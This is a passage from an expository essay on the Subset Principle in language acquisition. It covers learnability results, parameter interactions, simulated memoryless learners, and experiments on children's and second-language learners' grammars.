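Aravind Joshi pointed out in 1994 that the first way fails in general, even for context-free grammars. Their rules, such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", apply to a phrase whatever surrounds it. No algorithm can determine, for any two such grammars, whether the first one's language lies inside the second's. The reason is again the halting problem. For any computer program, one can write a context-free grammar that produces every string of symbols except a complete record of that program running until it halts.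 If the program never halts, no such record exists, and the grammar produces every string. So an algorithm that could tell whether the language of all strings lies inside this grammar's language could also tell whether the program halts.

If human grammars form a finite class, evolution could in principle have built in the knowledge of which grammars contain which others. The child would then need only a list that puts each grammar before any wider grammar that contains it. She would choose the first grammar on the list that fits what she has heard.

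A list of grammars would be too long to be inborn. Thirty parameters with two values each give more than a billion grammars, as Karimi and Piattelli-Palmarini note, and Gibson and Wexler (1994) put the number for 40 parameters at about a trillion. Listing a billion grammars in a fixed order takes roughly 30 billion bits, about five times what the human genome can store. Any inborn order would therefore have to come from something much more compact than a list, which leaves the third way.

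#### Simplicity

Simplicity, the most obvious candidate, favors the wrong rules, as it did with Dell's French *l*. Each added condition makes a rule longer and more restrictive, so a child who prefers short rules will tend to choose broad ones.

Preferring complicated grammars wouldn't solve this, because adding a condition to a rule narrows the language while adding an optional rule usually widens it, and both make the grammar longer. Lust gives an example in which the size of the language and the restrictiveness of the grammar favor different starting points. Sentences with a bare verb, such as "he ate", are a subset of the sentences with a verb that may or may not have an object, so by size a child should start with bare verbs. But a bare verb may come from deleting an object, as in "Tom bought and Sam ate the nougats", and a grammar that permits deletion has an extra rule. By restrictiveness,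 then, the child should start with full verb phrases. Gordon (2014), in *'learning paths' instead of parameters*, chooses size, as the definition of the Subset Principle requires, but this leaves the learner without a way to determine the size of a language from its grammar.

#### Default values

Parameters offer a more compact method. Each parameter could have an inborn default, the value that produces the narrower language, and the child would change it only when a sentence requires her to. For 30 parameters this takes 30 defaults instead of a billion entries.

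Janet Dean Fodor and William Sakas argued in 2005 that defaults alone are not enough. Two word-order parameters can illustrate why. One allows speakers to begin a sentence with its object, and the other allows them to begin it with any one phrase. Both are off by default. If both are on, a sentence may begin with its object and another phrase together.

| Object first | Any one phrase first | Sentences allowed |
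|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Mary cooked beans today |
| On | Off | The above, and "Beans Mary cooked today" |
| Off | On | The above, and "Today Mary cooked beans" |
| On | On | The above, and "Beans today Mary cooked" |

A child with both parameters off hears "Beans Mary cooked today". She has to turn on at least one parameter to account for the sentence, but either will do, and each choice changes only one default. If her language allows only objects to come first and she turns on the second parameter, she will wrongly accept "Today Mary cooked beans" and never hear anything that contradicts it. Turning on both would be even worse. Yet these parameters satisfy both the Subset Condition and the Independence Principle, because turning either one on always adds sentences, whatever the setting of the other.

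The child would make the right choice if she also had an inborn instruction to try the first parameter before the second. Such an order takes little memory to store, but it works only for some patterns of inclusion. With three parameters, for example, the first or the second alone might give a narrower language than the third alone, while the first and second together give a wider one. The child must then try each of the first two before the third, and the third before combining the first two. This order requires ranking combinations of parameters rather than single parameters, which in the worst case brings back the long list. Robin Clark described a related difficulty, in which interacting parameters create inclusions that neither creates alone.

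How serious this is depends on how real parameters interact. Crisma, Guardiano and Longobardi, in *Syntactic diversity and language learnability*, wrote a list of questions whose answers set 94 two-valued parameters in 69 languages from positive evidence only. The learner has less to do because it sets only the parameters that have a positive value, and because the answer for one parameter often settles others. Longobardi goes further and proposes that the child starts with no parameters, only a few general templates for how grammars can differ. A parameter would arise only when the evidence supports a positive answer to a yes-or-no question.

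That is good evidence that positive examples can be enough to identify a grammar, at least when the learner answers questions that linguists chose after studying the languages. It doesn't confirm the Subset Principle, because a learner can answer such questions without comparing the sizes of languages. A "yes" answer can replace one word order with another without making the language larger.

### Why a narrow start needs fine distinctions

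Mark Hale and Charles Reiss argued in 2003 that a child learning the sounds of a language should start with a large inventory of sounds and reduce it. The Subset Principle seems to suggest the opposite, that she should start with only a few, perhaps the vowels *i*, *a* and *u*, and add more as she hears them. But a child with only those three vowels must hear the vowel of "bit" as one of them, say the *i* of "beat". Each vowel in her small inventory covers a wide range of sounds, so she will accept "bit" as a way of saying "beat". Hearing "bit" can't correct her, because she registers it as "beat".

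Hale and Reiss illustrate the argument with playing cards, in a version that Odden (2022), in *Radical substance-free phonology and feature learning*, examines closely. A grammar is a condition that a card must meet, and a learner can state conditions only in terms of the features it can represent. Suppose the first card is the three of diamonds:

| Features the learner can represent | Narrowest hypothesis after the three of diamonds |
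|---|---|
| Each number and each suit | The three of diamonds |
| Whether the card has a number, and its suit | Any numbered diamond |
| Whether the card is a diamond | Any diamond |

If the true rule is "only threes", the last two learners have already overgeneralized, since they allow the six of diamonds. They can't correct this, because they can't represent the difference between a three and a six. The learner with all the features starts by allowing only the single card. When the three of clubs turns up, it drops the requirement about suit and keeps the one about number. Find-S did the same with Aldo's days. It could not have learned that Aldo cares about the wind if the record had left the wind out.

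To start with the narrowest hypothesis, a child must start with the most detailed descriptions of sounds. Hale and Reiss conclude that she is born with all the features that any language uses to tell sounds apart, and that part of learning is finding out which ones her language doesn't use.

Odden accepts that a learner can't recover a distinction she never stored, but he denies that the features have to be inborn. A sound passes through several stages of processing before it reaches the part of the mind that handles phonology, the sound system of a language. A child may at first treat two sounds as the same in her phonology while an earlier stage still distinguishes them. If she later finds that words with the two sounds behave differently, she can go back to the earlier record and split the category. In his words, "the mind learns about the phonological component". The only distinctions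 she can never recover are those her senses didn't register. To support this, he works out step by step how a learner could arrive at the features needed for Kerewe, a Bantu language, from its phonological rules.

Odden's answer weakens the case for inborn features much more than it weakens the point about the Subset Principle. The child he describes can recover from a category that is too wide only because another part of her mind has kept the finer detail and something she hears reveals the mistake. If neither holds, she is like the learner who can't tell a three from a six.

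Reiss has since defended inborn features again, with Volenec, in *Conquer primal fear*. They draw on logical arguments, experiments and proposals about how the brain might encode features. They agree with Odden that features have no articulatory or acoustic content, so the two sides now differ mainly over whether a child has to learn them. On either view, the child must be able to register more distinctions than her language uses.

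## Models of learners that hear one sentence at a time

A child could register every detail of a sentence and forget it a minute later. The learners in the proofs could check a new guess against everything they had seen, because they stored the examples or a substitute, such as a list of the hypotheses not yet ruled out. In their 2005 paper, *The Subset Principle in Syntax: Costs of Compliance*, Fodor and Sakas asked what happens when a learner with no such record follows the Subset Principle. They found that learning without a record is incompatible with the principle under assumptions common in research on language acquisition. The learner never adopts too broad a language, but it may never reach the right one.

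The argument rests on four assumptions. Nobody tells the child which sentences are wrong. She is memoryless, meaning she knows only her current hypothesis and the sentence she is hearing. She changes her hypothesis only when a sentence contradicts it. And every sentence she hears is a correct sentence of the target language.

Children remember some of what they hear. Modelers assume no memory of earlier sentences because using a complete record would take a lot of computation. In *Psychocomputational Models of Subset Principle Compliance in Simulated Language Learning*, a dissertation that Sakas supervised, Hoskey (2008) counts the analyses needed by a learner that checks each new sentence and rechecks all the earlier ones. The first ten sentences take 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 analyses.

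### What "consistent with the data" means

The usual statements of the rule require the narrowest language compatible with "the input" or "the data", which could mean the sentence the child has just heard or every sentence she has heard. Fodor and Sakas wrote a version that makes the role of memory explicit. When a new sentence contradicts the current hypothesis, the learner must choose "a smallest superset" of that sentence and whatever earlier ones it still remembers, and it may not go back to a language that it remembers rejecting. "A smallest" means one with no narrower competitor, so there may be several, and the learner may choose any of them.

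A memoryless learner doesn't remember earlier sentences or which languages she has rejected. She can therefore apply the Subset Principle only to the sentence she has just heard, by choosing a narrowest language that contains it. She must then give up anything her current hypothesis allows that this sentence doesn't support, which Fodor and Sakas call retrenchment.

Suppose there are only two possible sentences, *a* and *b*, and three possible languages: {a}, {b} and {a, b}. The target is {a, b}.

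| Sentence heard | Memoryless learner's guess | Guess of a learner that remembers both sentences |
|---|---|---|
| a | {a} | {a} |
| b | {b} | {a, b} |
| a | {a} | {a, b} |
| b | {b} | {a, b} |

The memoryless learner switches back and forth between hypotheses forever. Positive examples normally correct a hypothesis that is too narrow, provided the sentences it leaves out appear. Here every sentence of the target appears repeatedly, but each correction undoes the previous one.

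The class meets Angluin's condition, since *a* and *b* together are a telltale for {a, b}, and a learner that remembers both can safely guess the larger language. But a memoryless learner has only one sentence at a time, so it needs what Fodor and Sakas call a subset-free trigger, a single sentence of the target that belongs to no smaller language inside the target. Hoskey describes this as a telltale with one member. If {a, b} also contained a third sentence, *c*, that neither of the other languages had, the learner would guess the target on hearing *c*, and no later sentence would change that guess. If every sentence of the target also belongs to some smaller language inside it, the target is never a narrowest choice, so the learner never guesses it.

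Suppose a language has ten optional constructions, and for each one there is another possible language that lacks only that construction. A subset-free trigger must belong to none of those ten narrower languages, so it has to use all ten constructions at once, and small children hear few sentences that do.

### Clark's two parameters

In 1992 Robin Clark argued that the Subset Principle can't keep a learner from overgeneralizing when parameters interact. A simplified case with the same structure has two parameters, one that allows the verb to come first and one that allows the subject to come last.

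| Verb may come first | Subject may come last | Sentences allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | "Mary slept", "Mary cooked beans" |
| On | Off | Those two, "Slept Mary" and "Cooked Mary beans" |
| Off | On | Those two, "Slept Mary" and "Cooked beans Mary" |
| On | On | All five |

Suppose the target is the subject-last language. The child starts with both parameters off and hears "Slept Mary". Turning on either parameter would allow this sentence, and neither resulting language is narrower than the other, so the Subset Principle doesn't decide between them. She picks verb-first, then hears "Cooked beans Mary", which her grammar doesn't allow.

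Clark assumed that a child can change only one parameter at a time, a restriction known as the Single Value Constraint. It is attractive because it makes learning gradual. But from the verb-first language, the child can move only back to the starting point, which doesn't allow the new sentence, or to the language with both parameters on, which does. She moves to the second language and will accept "Cooked Mary beans" for the rest of her life. Clark concluded that the Subset Principle does not protect against this kind of error.

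Fodor and Sakas replied that the child in this story broke the Subset Principle. The subject-last language contains "Cooked beans Mary" and is narrower than the language she chose. Only the Single Value Constraint kept her from choosing it, because she would have had to make two changes at once, turning verb-first off and subject-last on. They consider the constraint acceptable as long as the Subset Principle overrides it whenever the two conflict.

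The reply is convincing, and there are independent reasons to doubt the constraint. Gibson and Wexler's 1994 model of parameter setting combined it with a second restriction, that the learner adopts a change only if the new grammar fits the current sentence. Hoskey recounts how Berwick and Partha Niyogi analysed that model in a small set of languages, none of which was a subset of another. For 12 of the 56 pairs of starting grammar and target, the learner could get permanently stuck. Removing either restriction eliminated this problem for every pair and made learning faster.

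Allowing the memoryless child to retrench doesn't solve her problem, however. Suppose the target language has both parameters on. She hears "Cooked Mary beans" and turns on verb-first, then hears "Cooked beans Mary". Her current hypothesis and the new sentence are the same as in Clark's case, but there she should drop verb-first and here she should keep it. She can't tell the two cases apart from what she still knows. She will alternate between the two middle languages if she always retrenches, and overgeneralize in Clark's case if she never does.

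Some memoryless learners don't face this choice. Find-S, the algorithm that learned on which days Aldo enjoys his sport, also keeps only its present hypothesis, and it never retrenches. It still reaches the same hypothesis as a learner with a perfect memory, because in a class closed under intersection everything it has allowed so far is safe to keep. Find-S would also solve the case of *a* and *b*, by widening {a} to {a, b}. Fodor and Sakas's rule for memoryless learners forbids that step because the smaller set {b} also contains *b*. In such classes, their reading is therefore stricter than it needs to be for safety.

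Word order is different because no language in the table lets a child who hears "Slept Mary" add only that sentence to her hypothesis. She also has to accept "Cooked Mary beans" or "Cooked beans Mary", which is a guess she may have to withdraw. How serious the argument is for human language therefore depends on how often grammars overlap in this way. Manzini and Wexler's ten kinds of reflexive are closed under intersection, so a child learning them could simply widen her hypothesis as Find-S does.

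### Exceptions that block general rules

Fodor and Sakas raise a second problem, which affects even learners with a good memory. Grammars contain exceptions as well as rules, as "donate" shows. Suppose a child can consider grammars that list individual verbs. She hears "I gave her the hat", and the narrowest grammar that fits allows this pattern with "give" only. When she hears "She told him a story", she adds "tell". The list of verbs she has heard is always narrower than a general rule covering all verbs of giving and telling, so she never adopts the rule. Even after hearing a hundred such verbs, she won't say "I emailed her the file" until she hears someone else use "email" this way.

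The same thing can happen to a whole construction. If a grammar may forbid question words at the front of a sentence and list particular questions as exceptions, every question the child hears becomes one more exception. (A memoryless learner does even worse, since she can't keep the list. On hearing "tell" she drops "give".)

In the puzzle with the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19, removing the bare list from the class was enough to make the learner generalize. A linguist can't remove all lists, because English speakers treat some verbs as exceptions. But the inborn restrictions on grammars could limit where lists are possible. If verbs can differ in whether they allow "give her the hat" but not in whether their objects follow them, a child will learn verb by verb which ones allow that pattern, and will learn from a single clear sentence that objects follow verbs.

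Children's mistakes suggest that even this allows lists too freely. A child who says "deliver the library the book", an error Berwick mentions, has probably never heard an adult use "deliver" that way. If she were choosing the narrowest grammar from a class that includes lists of verbs, she wouldn't say it. Either her class has no such lists at that age, or she isn't following the Subset Principle.

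### What a learner would have to remember

The most direct remedy for endless retrenchment is for the learner to remember some of the sentences it has heard. The narrowest language that contains several sentences is usually larger than the narrowest one that contains just the latest, so the learner gives up less of what it has learned. Choosing which sentences to remember is difficult, because a child who doesn't yet know the language can't tell which ones will matter.

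One simple policy is to store only the sentences that contradicted a guess, and to choose a narrowest language that contains all of them. This works for any finite class of languages. The target contains every stored sentence, so the learner never guesses a language strictly wider than the target. If it makes any other wrong guess, it eventually hears a sentence that contradicts that guess. The learner stores the sentence and can't make the same guess again. With a thousand possible languages, it changes its guess at most 999 times, and in practice far less often. The drawbacks are that it must check every candidate against the whole store, and that a misheard sentence stays there permanently.

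Alternatively, the learner can forget the sentences and remember which grammars it has rejected. In the case of *a* and *b*, it guesses {a}, hears *b* and crosses out {a}. Then it guesses {b}, hears *a* and crosses out {b}. Nothing narrower than {a, b} is left, so the learner may now guess {a, b}. Without noise, no sentence contradicts the target, so the learner never crosses it out and is never permitted to guess anything wider. But a single misheard sentence could eliminate the target permanently and permit the learner to guess languages that contain it.

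A learner can keep track of rejected grammars without a separate memory. Suppose it has an inborn list with narrower languages first, and always moves forward to the next language that fits the current sentence. It stores only its present hypothesis, but the position of that hypothesis on the list implies that all the earlier ones have failed. With the four word-order languages listed in the order of the table, this learner handles both of the cases in which the forgetful child failed. After verb-first fails, it tries subject-last, and if it then hears "Cooked Mary beans", it moves on to the language with both parameters on. This solution assumes that such a long list can be inborn.

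Fodor and Sakas also considered dividing the grammar into modules, so that a contradiction in one module would cause retrenchment only in that module. Hoskey finds this idea attractive but probably wrong for real languages, because parameters seem to interact across modules.

#### Designated triggers

Retrenchment would be unnecessary if the child set a parameter only when certain of its value. In 1998 Fodor proposed a learner that works this way. Each parameter value corresponds to a small piece of sentence structure, which Fodor called a treelet. When the learner can't analyse a sentence with its current grammar, it looks for treelets that would complete the analysis. If only one combination works, those values must be right, and the learner never has to give them up.

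In the word-order case, "Cooked Mary beans" requires the verb-first treelet whatever the value of the other parameter, while "Slept Mary" doesn't determine whether the treelet is needed. A learner that ignores "Slept Mary" and sets parameters permanently from the other sentences learns both troublesome targets correctly, even though it remembers no sentences.

To be certain, however, the learner has to know that no other analysis exists, so it must search for every analysis of each sentence it uses. Hoskey considers that too demanding for a human listener. Waiting for certainty also takes time. In a 2002 simulation with four parameters by Sakas and Eiji Nishimoto, the version of Fodor's learner that discarded all ambiguous sentences did worse than the versions that didn't. Sakas and Nishimoto had removed every language wider than the target beforehand.

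When one language lies inside another, no sentence can prove that the child is hearing the smaller one, such as a language where only objects, rather than any one phrase, may come first. The child's inborn knowledge would have to designate "Beans Mary cooked today" as the trigger for the narrower setting, even though the wider setting fits the sentence equally well. The child would then obey the Subset Principle without comparing languages, because the comparison would already be built into the list of triggers.

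### Simulated learners

Hoskey tested several of these ideas on 3,072 artificial languages that Fodor, Sakas and their colleagues had built at the City University of New York. The languages differ in 13 parameters and consist of word-order patterns modeled on those of natural languages. Many are subsets of others. Each simulated learner tried to learn every language 100 times. In each trial, it heard sentences drawn uniformly at random from the target language, without errors, and failed if it hadn't arrived at that language after 10,000 sentences.

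Most of the learners work from a map showing which languages lie inside which. They delete a language from the map when a sentence contradicts it, and they may adopt only a language that has no other language left inside it. The "retrench" learner uses the same map but deletes nothing. When a sentence contradicts its hypothesis, it picks a grammar that can analyse the sentence, then moves to narrower grammars that also can, until no narrower one can.

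The table gives averages over successful trials. A check is one attempt to analyse one sentence with one grammar.

| Learner | How it picks the next grammar | Trials learned | Sentences | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrench (no memory) | Any grammar that fits the sentence, then narrower ones | 95% | 188 | 586 |
| Lattice | At random among the permitted grammars | 100% | 859 | 1,589 |
| Decode | A random analysis of the sentence, used only if its grammar is permitted | 42% | 2,483 | 2,483 |
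| Decode, favoring defaults | The analysis with the most default values, used only if its grammar is permitted | 26% | 454 | 454 |
| Integrated | A permitted grammar that fits the sentence, if there is one | 100% | 140 | 140 |

Fodor and Sakas had declared the retrench learner incompatible with the Subset Principle. Their argument concerns particular languages, and the trials confirmed it on those, even though the learner scored 95% overall. Language 3 in the collection contains three narrower languages, and every one of its sentences belongs to at least one of them. It therefore has no subset-free trigger, and the retrench learner failed on all 100 trials. The problem is the same as in the case of *a* and *b*, but here it arose in languages that nobody designed to produce it.

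A subset-free trigger doesn't guarantee success within the limit either. Language 6754 has 279 sentences, and only one is a subset-free trigger. That sentence should occur about 36 times in 10,000 random sentences, yet the learner succeeded on only 35% of trials. When the trigger occurs, the target is one of the narrowest languages that contain it, but overlapping languages may be equally narrow, and the learner chooses among them at random. If the learner's current hypothesis already allows the trigger, the learner keeps that hypothesis. The learner did better on two languages with 12 triggers each, succeeding on 77% and 91% of trials.

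Remembering rejected grammars was enough for the lattice learner to succeed every time, but the two "decode" learners had the same memory and did worst of all. They rarely used it because, if the analysis they happened to find belonged to a grammar that wasn't yet permitted, they kept their old hypothesis and deleted no grammars.

In the version that favors default values, this can become a deadlock. Suppose a wider language has more default values than a narrower one inside it. The learner always prefers the wider language, but the rules don't let it adopt that language until it has rejected the narrower one. It never tries the narrower language, so it never rejects it. This could not happen if default values always went with narrower languages, as some theories of parameters assume, but in this collection they don't always do so.

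#### How much the map helps

Hoskey also ran learners that go through a fixed list of languages, narrower ones first. The target is on average halfway down the list, with about 1,500 languages before it. A list learner that stores no sentences but can check any number of grammars needed 22 sentences and 1,549 checks. One that also stores every sentence needed 16 sentences and 1,799 checks, which is six fewer sentences but 250 more checks. With at most two checks per sentence, a more realistic limit for a child, the list learner that stores no sentences needed 903 sentences.

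Hoskey concludes that a map works better than a list because the learner can skip languages unrelated to the target. The integrated learner's result of 140 checks supports this strongly, but the plain lattice learner's results hardly do. Under the same limit of two checks, the plain lattice learner needed 859 sentences, compared with 903 for the list learner. Its 1,589 checks were slightly more than the unrestricted list learner's 1,549. It still works through about half of all the languages, only in a random order. Most of the gain seems to come from using the current sentence to guide the choice of the next grammar.

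The integrated learner's figures also don't count some of its work. To find a permitted grammar that fits the sentence, the program looks up all the grammars that can analyse it and compares them with the permitted ones. Hoskey intends this as a stand-in for a child who builds one analysis using only treelets from permitted grammars, and acknowledges that the learner is given the knowledge of which grammars are permitted without having to work it out. When parameters interact, a real learner might have to work this out for every combination of values. The result is best read as showing how fast a learner could be if that problem were solved.

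Hoskey built a benchmark learner for speed alone, and it uses the map in the opposite direction. If a sentence isn't in a wide language, it isn't in any of the languages inside that one, so one failed check can eliminate a large part of the map. This learner needed about 16 sentences and 436 checks. It never remembers a sentence and never overgeneralizes, but it has to test the current sentence against all the widest languages remaining, which is more than anyone expects a child to do.

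Simple hints helped the lattice learner with the hard cases. One version counts how often it has tried languages contained in each wider language, and prefers permitted languages with high counts. It needed 901 sentences on average, about the same as the plain version. But in the second-slowest of each language's 100 trials, it needed an average of 968 sentences, compared with 1,454 for the plain version. Languages that contained many others were no longer harder to learn than the rest.

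The number of checks a learner needs to obey the Subset Principle also depends on how the languages are arranged. Hoskey built artificial collections of 100 languages in rows, with each language containing all those in the rows below. The retrench learner needed 132 checks on average in a tall collection of 50 rows of two, and 706 in a wide one of two rows of 50, because it must rule out every language directly beneath a candidate before adopting it. The lattice learner needed 158 checks in the tall collection and 363 in the wide one. Hoskey suspects that human languages form a wide arrangement, which would mean that obeying the principle takes many checks.

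These collections exaggerate the effect, however, because a wide row contains many languages nearly identical to the target. Each language has exactly one sentence that none of the languages below it has, so two languages in the same row differ in only one sentence each way. In the wide collection, a top-row language has 51 sentences, and a learner that has guessed another language in that row can discover its mistake from only one of them. Real grammars that differ in a parameter usually differ in many sentences. In a separate test with 100 languages that overlapped but never contained one another, the lattice learner needed 160 sentences when 4% of each language's sentences were unique to it, and 40 when 12% were.

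## Studies of children and second-language learners

Researchers can program a simulated learner to obey the Subset Principle, but they have to infer a person's hypothesis from what she says, how she interprets sentences and which sentences she accepts. If children follow the principle, they should start with the narrowest grammar that fits what they have heard and widen it only when a new sentence requires it. They should never need to retreat from a grammar that is too wide, because they should never adopt one.

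### Errors in recorded speech

Many children use "went" correctly for months and then begin to say "goed" as well. *A Theory of Language Learning* (2021) describes this U-shaped course as well established for past tenses and plural nouns. In 1992 Gary Marcus and his colleagues examined 11,521 irregular past-tense forms in the recorded speech of 83 children and found a median rate of 2.5% for errors like "goed". The rate stayed low from age two into the school years. Children made fewer errors on the irregular forms their parents used more often.

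Marcus and his colleagues concluded that these children have no faulty rule to unlearn. A child stores "went" in memory and also has a rule that can add "-ed" to any verb. Recalling "went" blocks the rule, but a young child sometimes fails to recall it and says "goed". The low rate supports this, since a child whose grammar treated both forms as correct would probably say "goed" more than one time in forty. But blocking goes beyond the Subset Principle, because it assumes that a verb normally has one past tense.

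Errors about which patterns a verb allows are harder to explain as lapses of memory. Bowerman and Croft, in *The Acquisition of the English Causative Alternation*, draw on records of Bowerman's two daughters from about age one, continuing for some forms into their teens. The girls' most frequent and persistent error of this type was to give an object to a verb that doesn't take one. One daughter asked at three, when her mother couldn't start the car, "How come you had a little troubling going it?" At seven she said that a magician "disappeared the green one", and at twelve that "salt clings it together". When she was five and her sister was about to touch a moth, she said "E's gonna die it. She's gonna make it die." She evidently knew the adult form and used both.

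A diary is a poor guide to how often children make errors like "He giggled me", because parents write down the odd sentences and leave out the thousands of ordinary ones. *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations* cites a study by Anna Theakston and colleagues that recorded speech much more densely and found no such errors.

#### Why an error doesn't refute the rule

Steven Pinker argued in 1989 that children can make these errors even when their grammars are essentially correct. In his theory, a child who hears "melt" used with and without an object extends the pattern to similar verbs, such as "shrink", but not to verbs of disappearing. In effect, she chooses the narrowest hypothesis from those that include or exclude whole families of verbs. Bowerman and Croft describe his two explanations for the errors that remain. Sometimes a speaker who can't think of the right verb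 temporarily extends the use of another, as adults also do. At other times the child has the wrong meaning for a verb. If she thinks that "fill" means something like "pour", then "Can I fill some salt into the bear?" follows from a correct grammar. She will stop saying it once she has seen enough containers become full without any pouring.

A child can also mishear. If somebody says "Whisper to Daddy what you want" and she misses the "to", she hears what seems to be a positive example of "whisper Daddy what you want", and the Subset Principle itself requires her to widen her grammar to fit it.

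That error would be compatible with the rule but recovery from it would not, because no later sentence contradicts a grammar that allows both patterns. If adults once had such a grammar and no longer do, some other mechanism must have removed the error. Pinker avoids this conclusion only if the errors were never part of the child's grammar.

Asking children to judge sentences helps to decide between these possibilities. A child who says "The clown laughed the man" only because she can't find the right words has no reason to accept the sentence from somebody else. In *Testing a computational model of causative overgeneralizations*, Ambridge, Doherty and colleagues (2022) studied children learning English, Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese and K'iche', a Mayan language. For each language, 48 four-year-olds judged whether sentences were acceptable, and 48 children aged four to six described events. The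 researchers found some evidence of errors in both tasks in all five languages. That makes it less likely that every error is a slip in speaking, although a four-year-old may also accept a sentence just because she understands it.

Parents' corrections could also help children stop making common errors, but they can't explain everything. *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations* points out that adults reject "The funny clown chuckled Lisa", although "chuckle" is so rare that hardly anyone can have learned this from being corrected. Ambridge (2012) adds that children and adults reject "The funny clown meeked Bart" when "meek" is an invented verb for a way of laughing. Nobody can have corrected their use of a verb they had never said before.

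### Reflexives and pronouns

Recorded speech is less useful for studying reflexives, because "John says that Tom admires himself" is a correct English sentence even if the child who says it wrongly uses "himself" to mean John. In *Item-based Constructions and the Logical Problem*, MacWhinney notes that researchers therefore have to test what children understand. He also says that children often break the rules for reflexives and pronouns even in carefully controlled experiments.

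In 1990 Yu-Chin Chien and Kenneth Wexler reported an experiment in which 177 children aged two and a half to seven answered questions about pictures. One picture showed Mama Bear touching herself while Goldilocks stood nearby, and the question was "Is Mama Bear touching her?" The right answer is no, but five- and six-year-olds gave it only about half the time. When the picture showed several bears, each touching herself, and the question was "Is every bear touching her?", the same age group answered correctly 84% of the time.

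A wrong parameter setting can't explain the first result, though it looks like overgeneralization, because "him" in "John admires him" can't mean John under any of the five values of Manzini and Wexler's parameter. Chien and Wexler concluded that the children knew the grammatical rule but not the conventions of conversation that limit when a name and a pronoun may happen to refer to the same person. Those conventions don't apply to "every bear", which doesn't name anyone, and the children did much better on sentences that used it.

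Sentences with two clauses test the parameter more directly. In other experiments, Chien and Wexler had children act out instructions such as "Kitty says that Sarah should point to herself", where Kitty was a puppet and Sarah was the child. The Subset Principle predicts that English-speaking children will choose the nearer antecedent, Sarah, from the start. The youngest children often didn't, and accuracy improved until about age six. Wexler and Chien suggested that young children know the rule for reflexives but haven't yet learned that "herself" is one. This explanation reconciles the results with the prediction, but it contradicts Berwick's suggestion that a child should at first treat an unknown word of this kind as a reflexive.

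Even perfect results from English-speaking children would be weak evidence for the Subset Principle, since English has the narrowest value and the children could have learned it another way. Children learning Japanese or Korean are a better test because, under the principle, they should start by rejecting readings that the adults around them accept.

### Sentences with two readings

In 1994 Stephen Crain, Weijia Ni and Laura Conway extended the Subset Principle from sets of sentences to sets of situations. *Higher-Order Logical Reasoning in Preschool Children* gives the example "All T-shirts are not dried." This can mean that every T-shirt is still wet, or only that not all of them are dry. Both readings are true if every T-shirt is wet, but only the second is true if just one is wet, so the first reading is true in a subset of the situations in which the second is true.

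In some languages, including Mandarin, the corresponding sentence has only the first reading. A child who gave it the second reading would never discover her mistake from hearing the sentence used truthfully, because the second reading is true whenever the first is. Under the semantic subset principle, she starts with the reading that is true in fewer situations and adds the other only if she hears someone use the sentence when the first is false.

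Musolino, Crain and Rosalind Thornton reported results in 2000 that fit this prediction. They showed 20 children aged four to seven a scene in which some horses jumped over a fence and another did not. A puppet then said, "Every horse didn't jump over the fence." Adults accepted this as true, taking it to mean that not every horse jumped. The children accepted it only 7.5% of the time, apparently because they took it to mean that no horse jumped.

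The children might have been following word order, since "every" comes before "not" in that sentence. The two explanations make different predictions for "The Smurf didn't buy every orange". Word order favors "not every orange", while the narrower reading is "no orange". Children mostly chose "not every orange". A defender of the principle can reply that adults don't use this sentence to mean "no orange" either, and that children may not consider the narrower reading at all. That reply is fair, but it means the experiments support the principle only where word order predicts the same result.

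Julien Musolino criticized the principle in 2006, although his own experiments had supplied some of the evidence for it. In work with Jeffrey Lidz published the same year, five-year-olds accepted the "not every" reading much more often when the sentence drew a contrast, as in "Every horse jumped over the log, but every horse didn't jump over the fence." The wider reading must have been available to many of them all along, and the first experiment had measured how easily they found it. A child's refusal to accept a reading is therefore poor evidence that her grammar forbids it, though children may still have a narrower grammar at age two or three.

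Children's interpretation of the word "or" provides better support. In English, "The pig didn't eat the carrot or the pepper" means that the pig ate neither. Japanese-speaking adults take the corresponding sentence to mean that there was at least one of the two the pig didn't eat, which is also true if it ate just one. Japanese children often understand it as English speakers do. Crain, Goro and Thornton (2006) present studies of English- and Japanese-speaking children as evidence for Universal Grammar that accounts based on experience struggle to explain. Word order can't explain the Japanese children's interpretation, because in Japanese the negation comes at the end, after "carrot or pepper".

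*Negation and Free Choice Inference in Child Mandarin* reports a similar difference between children and adults for sentences about what somebody was not allowed to do. When the negation was in the same clause as "allowed" and "or", children took the sentence to rule out both options, while adults took it to rule out only the two together. The children can't have copied their reading from adults, since adults don't share it. But when the negation was outside that clause, children and adults agreed on the wider "not both" reading. The children therefore did not always choose the narrower reading, and a defender of the Subset Principle has to explain why it applied to one sentence and not the other.

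#### Do children need the principle?

Gualmini and Schwarz (2009), in *Solving Learnability Problems in the Acquisition of Semantics*, argued that children can use other cues to correct a reading that is too wide. One such cue is a longer sentence that contains the misunderstood one. Suppose a child learning English wrongly thinks that "don't eat the carrot or the pepper" means "don't eat both". Her father says, "If you don't eat the carrot or the pepper, you won't get dessert." She eats only the carrot and gets dessert anyway. On her reading her father was wrong, since she didn't eat both, but on the correct reading he was right. True uses of the shorter sentence can't contradict her reading. Inside an "if" clause, however, that reading makes a stronger claim, so an ordinary true sentence can reveal her mistake.

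*The Nature of the Semantic Stimulus* looked for this kind of evidence in the speech that children hear, using the word "every" as its example. It found that interpreting "every" too generally can make what adults say violate the conventions of conversation, often enough for children to rule out those interpretations. For instance, a child who thinks "every" means "at least one" should find it strange when her mother watches her eat a plateful of peas and then asks, "Did you eat every pea?"

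Musolino, Laity d'Agostino and Piantadosi (2019), in *Why We Should Abandon the Semantic Subset Principle*, go further and call the principle flawed and obsolete. Responding to an article by Vincenzo Moscati and Crain, they complain that the article never defines the hypothesis clearly and ignores the available alternatives. The argument that children need the principle now looks weak, because the situations in which they hear sentences also give them information. But even if children could do without the principle, we would still need to explain why Japanese and Mandarin children start with a reading that adults don't use.

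### Adults whose first language is wider

Adults learning a second language already have a grammar, which may be too wide for the new language. Japanese and Korean speakers learning English, for example, may treat "himself" like their own reflexives. But if the Subset Principle applies again to each new language, they should begin with the narrow English value and have nothing to unlearn.

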